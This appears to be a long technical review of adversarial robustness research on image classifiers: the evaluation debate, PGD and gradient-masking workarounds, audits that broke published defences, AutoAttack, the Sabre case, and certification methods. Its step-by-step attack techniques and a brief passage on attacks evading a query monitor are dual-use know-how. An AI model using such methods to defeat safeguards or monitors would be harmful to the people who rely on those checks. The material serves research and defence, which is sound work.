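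These results favor norm-ball training more than the group's argument does. The trained network was harder to fool in one step, so the attacker had to send more images and the monitor caught more attacks. Training cut the wins of a gradient-free attack from 24 to 13, though the exact figures may be unreliable because the simulation seems to have let changes accumulate beyond the usual budget. Without the monitor, the same attack eventually fooled the trained network on every image, although the network kept 81.3% accuracy against it in an ordinary test.

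A larger problem with the gradient attack is that it requires the model's weights, and someone who has them can run every step on a private computer without being monitored. In one of the real incidents that Eykholt's group describes, Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, left code and credentials exposed on a misconfigured server, and an intruder could have downloaded its model. After such a leak, the model has to withstand attack on its own, as the standard rules assume. The standard for defences is high because robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call "a negative goal", meaning that a defender has to show that no attack works.

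### A good problem that stayed unsolved

Nicholas Carlini, who led the group that wrote those evaluation guidelines, has spent years breaking published defences. He raised the other objection in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers at an Alignment Workshop. He showed them a picture of a cat that a classifier labels guacamole after an invisible change. He agreed that this is no real threat, since "no one is going to turn cats into guacamole", but it bothers him that the field still couldn't build a model that gets the picture right when any five-year-old can.

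Carlini counts more than nine thousand papers in ten years on making models give an altered picture the same label as the original, with "very limited progress on this one small problem". The best defences had improved little in four years, and he could break one from a leading security conference by changing one character of code. The problem should have been easier than most, because its goal can be written in one line and anyone who can train a model can also attack it. An attack uses the same gradient method as training, but it changes the picture to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. Carlini contrasts this with an ordinary compiled program, where no gradient leads to the bugs and people have to hunt for them one at a time. His listeners wanted language models that never explain how to build a bomb, but they had no formula for success, and he thought they might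 have less time.

He had made a similar complaint about his own field in 2022, in the slides of *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. Between 2014 and 2022, image generators had improved enough to draw a corgi in sunglasses riding a bike through Times Square, while research on adversarial examples had made little progress. He also compared the field with cryptography, which needed less than six years to reach AES, a standard cipher that he calls "basically perfect". In robustness research, undergraduates were still breaking newly published defences. The comparison with ciphers is a little unfair, because cipher designers can choose any function that scrambles data well, whereas a classifier's output also has to match human judgement about which pictures show cats.

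In the talk, Carlini suggests that the problem may have been too hard because the attacker could see the whole model and change every pixel. He advises his audience to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial example problem as a special case: "Because if it is, you're going to lose." His advice applies the defenders' containment argument to a research programme, since a field that cannot solve the small problem cannot solve a larger one that includes it.

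The advice is sound for problems that include the small problem, as long as the small problem stays unsolved. But few problems in AI safety literally include it. A language model that reads only text never has to classify a perturbed photograph, so the record on images is a discouraging analogy for its developers but proves nothing. Carlini himself said, when asked, that text might be easier to defend because it offers an attacker far fewer inputs, though he thought it would be much harder to tell whether a defence had worked.

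He didn't say in the talk how to choose a problem that avoids the trap. In the 2022 slides he had separated worst-case attacks from practical ones, and written of the practical ones that "we still have a chance!". This brings him close to Eykholt's group and to Gilmer's, although he started from a different complaint. The standard rules let the attacker know everything about the model but change the input very little. Many real attackers can make large changes but know much less about the model. A pirate, for example, can crop a whole video but has never seen the filter's weights. Allowing larger changes makes defense harder, and hiding the weights makes it easier, so a more realistic problem could be harder or easier than the norm ball, depending on which effect is larger.

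Defenders have several replies to the pessimism. Stanislav Fort takes the same nine thousand papers as a reason to try harder on images. Mangal and colleagues argue that a solution must exist under the mild condition that any two images with different labels are at least 2ε apart. The balls of radius ε around them then overlap at most at their edges, so some function can be right on every image and everywhere in its ball. They add that such a function can vary gradually enough for an efficient proof of its robustness. People recognise the cat without trouble, which is also evidence that the task is possible. But training may not be able to find such a function, and ten years of slow progress could mean either that nobody has found the right method or that there is no practical one.

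A better reply uses Carlini's own evidence. He says he can find out in two days whether a defence for images works, and that probably nobody in the world can do this for a language model. Researchers could see that progress had stopped because they were all using the same fixed test. On a vaguer problem, they might have published as many papers and believed they were making progress. A proxy that nobody solves can still be worth having if it exposes failure early and people act on the result.

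### Where the sides part

Few people on either side expect real attackers to stay inside the ball. Most of their remaining disagreement concerns five questions of fact.

1. Can anyone trust the measurements? Carlini thinks a competent attacker can check an image defence quickly. Gilmer's group points to 18 defences that turned out weaker than their makers had reported, and doubts that the difficulty will go away, because computing the metric exactly is NP-hard.
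2. Can proofs replace attacks? Mangal and colleagues expect certification to end the cycle of broken defences. Their critics can answer that a proof covers only the set of changes it names.
3. Is the problem solvable in practice? The slow record counts against it, and the existence argument shows only that a solution isn't ruled out.
4. What does failure reveal? Defenders infer that a model whose answer flips after a meaningless change has learned the wrong features. Gilmer and colleagues say that errors an adversary finds "are still just errors", worth removing like any others.
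5. Does success transfer? A robust network might resist changes it never trained on, or the training method might work for other kinds of change and other kinds of model. If neither is true, the first group of critics is right even if someone solves the norm-ball problem completely.

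## Did a precise definition make evaluation trustworthy?

Gilmer's group doubted the field's measurements, while Carlini thought a competent attacker could check an image defence in two days. Several teams have since re-attacked published defences under the rules their makers had chosen. Most of the teams' attacks are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD). Many of the faulty evaluations they found went wrong because PGD had failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

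### The standard attack, step by step

PGD looks for the point in the ball where the model's loss is highest. Under an L∞ limit it repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, as only the sign of each weight did with the linear classifier.
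4. Project the result back onto the ball. For L∞ this means clipping each value separately. Suppose a value started at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the value has climbed to 107 and the next step takes it to 109, the projection puts it back to 108.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times, then restart from another random point. The attacker wins if any run ends in a wrong label.

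Restarts help because the loss surface of a deep network is bumpy, and a run can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere in the ball. For L2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε.

### How a gradient can mislead

PGD is only as good as its gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before classifying the picture. Any value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, so a tiny change usually has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the model looks perfectly robust. But an attacker who moves a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, a larger change than the usual ε of 0.031 would otherwise permit. Adversarial pictures still exist, but the defence prevents PGD from finding them,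 which is called gradient masking.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence's design causes masking, and found a way round each. One is shattered gradients, which rounding can produce. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step were a similar smooth function. This method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Often it is enough to compute the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged.

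Randomness also makes gradients unreliable. One defence resized and padded each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Finally, gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a long chain of calculations. PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to clean up a picture before classifying it, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the chain and reduced accuracy to 9%.

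Masking can also arise by accident from rounding. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks to zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 1. When the model is very confident, the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed this on a CIFAR-10 network made by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD barely worked until Croce and Hein divided all the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions.

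An outsider can often spot gradient masking in a published table. A larger ε gives the adversary more options, so it cannot raise a model's accuracy under attack. An attacker with the weights can ignore them, so attacks that use gradients should do at least as well as attacks that don't. Many small steps should beat one large step, an unlimited attack should always succeed, and random guessing should not find errors that PGD misses. Athalye and colleagues list violations of these five expectations as warning signs. Some of the expectations follow strictly from the definition and others are rules about competent attacks, but all of them depend on the definition being exact.

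### What the audits found

Athalye's group then applied these ideas to nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof of it. One of them described a way to detect adversarial images and was not meant as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, one of them from Mądry's team. Because the nine were nearly all the papers of this kind at the conference, the proportion is a fair measure of the state of the field that year.

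Goodfellow himself had co-written one of the seven defenses. It replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, to make the network less linear. With adversarial training added, he and his colleagues reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. But in their own tests, adversarial pictures built for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, a warning sign because full knowledge should make an attack at least as effective. Athalye's group got accuracy down to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the thermometer encoding.

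Researchers who proposed defences responded by testing them more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who tried their own adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

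The team chose defences that illustrated different ideas and took only one where several seemed alike, so the result is not a 100% failure rate for the field. But they made the selection before they knew the results, and they reported every case. Some circumvented defences also kept part of their accuracy under attack. One detector-based classifier fell from 55% to 37%. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately makes the network's output jump so that gradients are useless, fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. In twelve of the thirteen cases, the defence's developers replied and confirmed the new results.

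The auditors needed no new techniques. The mistakes were mostly small and specific to each case. One defence ended by taking the exponential of a number and then its logarithm. These operations cancel mathematically, but on a computer they ruined the gradients. Another defence was tested with a custom version of PGD that left out the sign. The auditors thought a third team "seemed to have done everything right". Its defence used one detector per class to reject suspicious images, but its test attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although an attacker has to fool only one. A better-aimed attack cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

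### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to design the attack for each defence. They argued that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Croce and Hein drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Because even people who tried to follow the published guidelines made mistakes, Croce and Hein wanted a test that leaves the user nothing to adjust. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

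- *APGD with cross-entropy* is PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with a step of 2ε, checks at fixed points whether the loss is still rising often enough, and if not halves the step and returns to the best point so far. This removes the most common setting that people got wrong.
- *APGD with the DLR loss* replaces cross-entropy, which fails on very confident models. If z stands for the class scores, the loss is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, divided by the gap between the highest score and the third highest, with a minus sign. With scores of 5, 4 and 1 that gives −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and multiplying every score by 1,000 still gives −0.25. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
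- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss inside the ball. It uses gradients too, but sometimes works on models whose gradients defeat PGD.
- *Square Attack* uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, judging only by the model's output scores, so masking cannot mislead it in the same way.

In Croce and Hein's results on four networks, where one attack is weak, another is stronger. The figures are the percentage of test images still classified correctly under attack.

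| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's team, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry's team, digits | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Atzmon's team, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

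AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 published models whose output involves no randomness, and came within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models, including 8 where it exceeded 30, but was only a few points for most of the rest. Among nine further models with random components, seven scored more than 10 points below their reported accuracy.

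One model allows an unusual check on AutoAttack because its makers trained it, on handwritten digits, so that they could prove a lower bound on its robust accuracy. That bound is 93.32%, and AutoAttack's upper bound is 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The makers' own attack gave 96.38%, an overestimate of at least 2.4 points. This is only one network on an easy dataset, though, and its makers built it to be easy to analyse.

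AutoAttack does worse on less orderly models. Of the four defences that both groups tested, AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr's team had broken completely. It also could not be applied directly to systems that detect and reject adversarial images. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the process further by having a program assemble the ensemble, using AutoAttack's attacks as building blocks. That helps with choosing among known attacks, but it doesn't answer the objection that a new defence may need a new attack.

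Croce and colleagues deal with the objection in RobustBench by accepting only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization loop when classifying. These rules exclude almost exactly the three kinds of gradient masking that Athalye's group had described. They also run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures, and they list any lower robust accuracy that another attack has achieved.

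AutoAttack now also prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. On k-Winners-Take-All, it had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, a classic warning sign of an unreliable evaluation. Restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced the model's measured accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. In the 2021 edition of the leaderboard, only this model had triggered the warning. For the three best CIFAR-10 entries at the time, the lowest accuracy found by any other attack was within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's result.

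The rules that make the leaderboard reliable also exclude some models, including those that use randomness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help to prove it, and that their rules may bias the ranking. They say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

### Sabre

By 2024, researchers testing a new defence could use guidelines, a free standard attack, a public leaderboard and the lessons of two well-known audits. Even so, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence whose true robust accuracy was about zero. Sabre filters an image to remove adversarial noise, then passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Its makers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared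 with 29% for the previous best defence.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that some of the defense's reported results were impossible. The defense reportedly kept about 92.66% accuracy under attack at an L∞ radius of 0.5, where an adversary can turn every picture into the same grey square. On a set of speech recordings, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under twenty steps of PGD, but worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy without an attack because the ball always includes the unmodified input. To make a point about reviewing, Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 a copy of the evaluation guidelines and images of the paper and asked what looked suspicious. GPT-4 flagged both errors, and Carlini then checked its answers himself.

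The cause was one line of code that wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, a technique for attacking defences that have no usable gradient. The filter did have a usable gradient, and the wrapper replaced it with a worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran Sabre's original evaluation. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%, and it reached zero with 100 attack steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also zero.

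The makers accepted that the attack worked and released a new version, which rounded the pixels with a function meant to have a usable gradient. Because of a bug, that gradient pointed away from the adversarial images almost everywhere. Carlini added a wrapper and broke the CIFAR-10 model he had trained with their code. A third version, complete by 27 May 2024, rounded the inputs again and appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. He broke it the same day by switching off the rounding during the attack. Attacking the fourth version with PGD raised its accuracy to 100%, so he negated the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. When he sent the makers the adversarial images for this version, they would not check them.

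Their written reply to Carlini's first criticisms suggests that they had misunderstood robust accuracy, which depends on whether an adversarial picture exists, not on whether an attack finds it. They agreed that his argument about the grey square was "theoretically sound", but said that it did not guarantee that any attack would find such a picture. They had also taken an "adaptive attack" to mean the best of several ready-made attacks, and had excluded attacks that don't use gradients from their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

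By Carlini's count, Sabre was the second such case at this conference in two years. Two cases are weak evidence of how many bad defences reviewers reject, but these errors were visible in the paper's tables.

### Since Sabre

More recent cases include some better-known methods. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews several of these results while presenting a new testing tool. Diffusion purification revives PixelDefend's idea with modern image generators. It adds noise to a picture, removes the noise with the generator and classifies the result. In work published in 2025, Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients through this process correctly and properly accounted for its randomness, and the method's robustness collapsed. A second group independently reached the same conclusion. The method combines randomness with a long chain of calculations, and Athalye's group had warned about both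 seven years earlier.

Also in 2025, Li and colleagues found that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. This is more worrying because TRADES is a widely used relative of adversarial training, the one approach that had survived the early audits. Guo's group described an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It exploits cases where one part of the loss dominates the others and misdirects the search. The count does not show whether AutoAttack was off by a hundredth of a point or by ten. Second-hand summaries can also be inaccurate. Talluri writes that Croce and Hein found errors above 10 points in most cases, but they found them in 13 of 49.

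### Refutable, but not reliable

The audits differ too much to show a trend. One covered a whole conference, one picked its cases to make a point, and one included many ordinary adversarially trained models. But all of them give reason not to accept a robustness figure from a model's developers without checking it. If the precise definition was supposed to make researchers' own evaluations accurate, it had still not done so by 2024.

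The evidence gives much stronger support to a more modest claim, that a precise definition lets outsiders settle disputes. An outsider can refute a claim of norm-ball robustness by producing images that lie inside the ball and that the model mislabels. Anyone can check both conditions, so nobody has to argue about whether the failure matters. This is why twelve teams could accept that their defences had failed. The definition also let people see, before anyone had run an attack, that some of Sabre's results were impossible.

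The time it takes to find an error varies widely. Carlini broke one version of Sabre in a day, but at least one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 audit was released in 2018 and went unbroken for over a year. He also co-wrote both of the early audits and the evaluation guidelines, so a good deal of the field's self-correction has depended on one unusually persistent person.

The counts therefore suggest that a precise definition made false claims easy to refute but not rare. Trust has to come from repeated attacks by other people, and it is strongest for plain, deterministic, adversarially trained networks. The measured robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team fell only three points when AutoAttack replaced the earlier tests, and by 2021 the two best attacks on it differed by 0.03 points. This is good evidence that its robust accuracy is close to 44%, but that figure is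 still an upper bound, and the attacks might miss the same adversarial examples.

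## Did proofs arrive, and how far do they reach?

A lower bound to compare with the 44% for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network requires a proof. A certifier takes a network, an image and a radius ε, and returns yes only if it has proved that no point in the ball changes the label. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if a yes is never wrong, and complete if a no always comes with an adversarial example. Complete certification is NP-complete for deep networks, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast on all of them. They have accepted long computations, used quick approximations that fail to certify some robust images, or designed networks on which a quick approximation works well.

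### Interval bounds on a two-unit network

The quickest approximation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. A network with two inputs and two hidden units can show how this works and how it fails. ReLU(z), a very common non-linear step in image classifiers, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

score = h1 + h2 − 0.2

Suppose a positive score means "frog" and the input is x = (0.5, 0.3). Then h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0.3 and the score is 0.3. The adversary may change each coordinate of x by up to ε = 0.1.

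1. The input x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and at most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The sum x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h2.
4. The score is therefore at least 0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so the method cannot certify the input, even though the input is safe. Neither unit switches off inside the box, so the score is (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.2, which simplifies to 2x1 − 0.7. Its lowest value is 0.1, at x1 = 0.4. The interval bound is lower because it adds the minimum of h1, which occurs at x2 = 0.4, to the minimum of h2, which occurs at x2 = 0.2, as if x2 could take both values at once. In a deep network, such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

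Interval bounds are still useful because they take little more computation than an ordinary run of the network and have gradients. Developers can therefore include the bound in the training loss, which pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight. Mangal's group calls this certified training and thinks certification is mainly useful in this form, since a loose certifier becomes practical once the weights are trained to suit it.

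### Linear bounds and branching

A better certifier carries formulas through the network and puts in numbers only at the end. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so h1 ≥ x1 − x2 and h2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.5. Adding these cancels x2 and gives a score of at least 2x1 − 0.7, which is at least 0.1, so the input is proven safe.

With a radius of 0.14, the difference x1 − x2 can be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.48, so h1 may be on or off. Any line α(x1 − x2) with a slope α between 0 and 1 still lies on or below the ReLU. Using that line for h1, the lowest possible score works out at

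−0.18 + 0.2α

A slope of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.08, which is inconclusive, but raising the slope to 1 lifts the bound to 0.02 and proves the input safe. A large network has many such slopes, and the certifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tunes them by gradient ascent on graphics processors.

When no choice of slopes is good enough, the certifier can split the problem into two branches. In one, h1 is on, and the score is 2x1 − 0.7, which is at least 0.02. In the other, h1 is off, and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.7. The minimum there is also 0.02, provided the certifier adds the condition that x2 is at least x1. Without that condition, the minimum would be −0.18, at the corner where x1 = 0.36 and x2 = 0.16, but h1 is on at that corner because x1 exceeds x2. The β in the program's name refers to its method of adding such conditions to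 the bounds.

Both branches are positive, so the proof is finished. Given enough time, this search always ends in a proof or a counterexample. But k undecided units can produce 2ᵏ branches, which is more than a million for 20 units. Mangal's group cites 2021 results in which the leading methods settled at most 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network, taking up to five minutes per image.

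### Networks that cannot change quickly

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves. Let Δ be the margin by which a classifier's top class outscores the runner-up on a given input, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for that margin. The classifier then assigns the same label to every input closer than Δ/K to the original. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of this work, stresses that computing a certificate takes one ordinary run of the model, provided that K is known.

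Finding the smallest valid K is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so developers multiply the constants of the layers instead. For an ordinary network, the product is usually so large that Δ/K is too small to be useful.

For the two-unit network, the product bound is exact under L2 distance but too conservative under L∞. Under L2, the first layer stretches any change by a factor of √2, the ReLU step doesn't stretch it, and the final sum adds another factor of √2. The product is 2, so the certified radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This matches the true radius, since the score 2x1 − 0.7 reaches zero at x1 = 0.35. Under L∞, each layer can double the largest change, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only 0.075, although the true radius is still 0.15. The Lipschitz check therefore fails to certify robustness at ε = 0.1, as the interval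 method did.

The L2 product is exact here because the first layer is a rotation followed by uniform scaling. Many designers of Lipschitz networks build their layers from rotations and similar length-preserving maps for this reason. Errors multiply across layers, so if every layer's constant is 10% too high, the product over 20 layers is 6.7 times what it should be.

Relying on Lipschitz bounds limits what designers can build. Mangal and colleagues point out that standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no Lipschitz bound, and that the usual bound for residual blocks, which most deep image networks contain, is loose. Hu and colleagues made residual blocks easier to certify by keeping one branch linear, but this also made the blocks less expressive. The group's claim that a robust function can also be easy to certify rests on a theorem by Leino, one of its members. For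 well-separated classes, there is a function whose distance from a change of label is exactly Δ/K at every point, but ReLU networks need extra capacity to approximate it.

### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it never looks inside. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The certificate belongs to this voting procedure, not to the original network. If the winning class has probability p of winning on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

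R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019. When an adversary moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r, and the two clouds largely overlap if r is small compared with σ. In the worst case the winner's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

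With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, more than twice the L2 radius of 0.5 that RobustBench uses on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 0.5, the winning class still has at least about 91% of the vote.

Certifying robustness in L∞ is much harder than in L2. A change of at most ε in each of d values can have an L2 length of ε√d, so a safe L∞ radius is R divided by √d. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 5.4/255, short of the usual 8/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, it is about 0.8/255, against the usual 4/255. To reach 4/255 with the same p, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of 2.6 times the whole range from black to white. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this crude conversion gives state-of-the-art certified L∞ robustness.

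The computer also has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies, and the classifier has to give the same answer on every one. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because it takes so long.

### From certified images to future ones

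A certificate concerns one image, while a user cares about images that have not arrived yet. Mangal's group proved a theorem that connects them. Let D be the distribution from which ordinary images come, and let D′ be any distribution that an adversary can produce by moving each image by at most ε. Then, for a classifier F,

certified accuracy of F on D ≤ accuracy of F on D′

The theorem makes two assumptions. Images with different true labels must lie at least 2ε apart, and no change of size ε or less may alter an image's true label. The proof is short:

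1. Accuracy on D′ is the probability that F gives the true label of the altered image.
2. By assumption, the altered image has the same true label as the original.
3. The probability that F gives this label after the adversary's change is at least the probability that it gives it after every permitted change.
4. Certified accuracy counts only images on which F provably does so, so it cannot be larger.

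The proof relies only on the second assumption, which the first makes plausible. Both fail if ε is too large. Researchers also know the certified accuracy only on a test set, not on D itself. With 10,000 test images, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) allows an error of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 500 images, 1% of ImageNet's validation set, it allows about 6 points.

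A deployed system can also run a certifier on each input and decline to answer when certification fails. Mangal and colleagues prove that any answer such a system gives is the same one it would have given to the unaltered input. This guarantee holds for every input, not only on average, but the original answer may have been wrong. An attacker can also make the system useless by altering inputs so that it declines to answer. Because the certifier must be very fast, Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz networks, whose constant K the developer can compute in advance, and consider smoothing and branching too slow.

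### Certified accuracy so far

*LipNeXt* (2026) introduces Lipschitz networks with up to billions of parameters and compares them with earlier ones. The table gives results for some of the earlier networks as percentages of test images. The radii are L2 distances, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images in 200 classes.

| Network | Test set | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
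|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| LiResNet (2024) | Tiny-ImageNet | 40.9 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |

The new networks beat all of these on every measure except CIFAR-10 at 108/255, where AOL's 49.0% from 2022 was still the best result. The radii are small. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about two thirds of one step on the 0-255 scale.

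Certification greatly reduces accuracy. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that an adversarially trained network kept about 85% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, which is larger than any radius in the table. The certified networks listed for the same test set have much lower accuracy even on clean images. The two kinds of figure describe different networks, so they do not bound one unknown number from above and below, as the figures in the first section did. An adversarially trained network may be as robust as the attacks suggest, but its Lipschitz product is too large to prove it. Developers of certified networks give up some flexibility to make a proof possible.

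In 2024, De Palma and colleagues certified about 35% of CIFAR-10 images under L∞ at the usual 8/255, using a network trained partly on interval bounds. The network's clean accuracy was about 53%. The certified share is lower than the 44% accuracy that Mądry's 2017 network keeps under AutoAttack.

Smoothing produced the most striking result on full-size ImageNet pictures. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified about 71% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, using the image generator from diffusion purification to clean up each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Unlike the robustness claimed for purification, this guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks tried, because the radius is calculated from the classifier's votes on the noisy copies. The guarantee is too small to be useful in L∞, however, because dividing 0.5 by the square root of the image's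 150,528 colour values leaves a radius of about a third of a colour step.

### The verification competition

Certified training gives the prover control over the network. Proving things about a network that someone else has trained is harder. Researchers have compared tools for doing this every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and none for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

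Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN beat six other tools to win the 2025 competition. In the main track it settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The table shows its results on six of the problem sets, including some from the secondary track.

| Problem set | Parameters | Settled | Proved | Counterexample |
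|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 | 68 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 100 | 29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 137 | 38 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 125 | 0 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 17 | 1 |

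These shares are not certified accuracies, because the proposers chose the problems to be interesting. For the transformers, they discarded images that an attack could break or a simple certifier could prove. The remaining problems had a radius of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds, and the transformers had only two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy. Problems on a large network are not necessarily hard. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let the adversary change just one pixel, so solving all 18 shows little about changes to whole ImageNet pictures.

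Progress has been greatest on small networks. In the original work on ACAS Xu, proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled every problem, taking at most 116 seconds on each. The ACAS Xu properties concern whole regions of flight situations, with each situation described by five numbers, instead of small balls around test examples. Tools developed largely on norm-ball problems now prove useful properties of controllers, which is some evidence that the methods transfer, at least to networks with few inputs.

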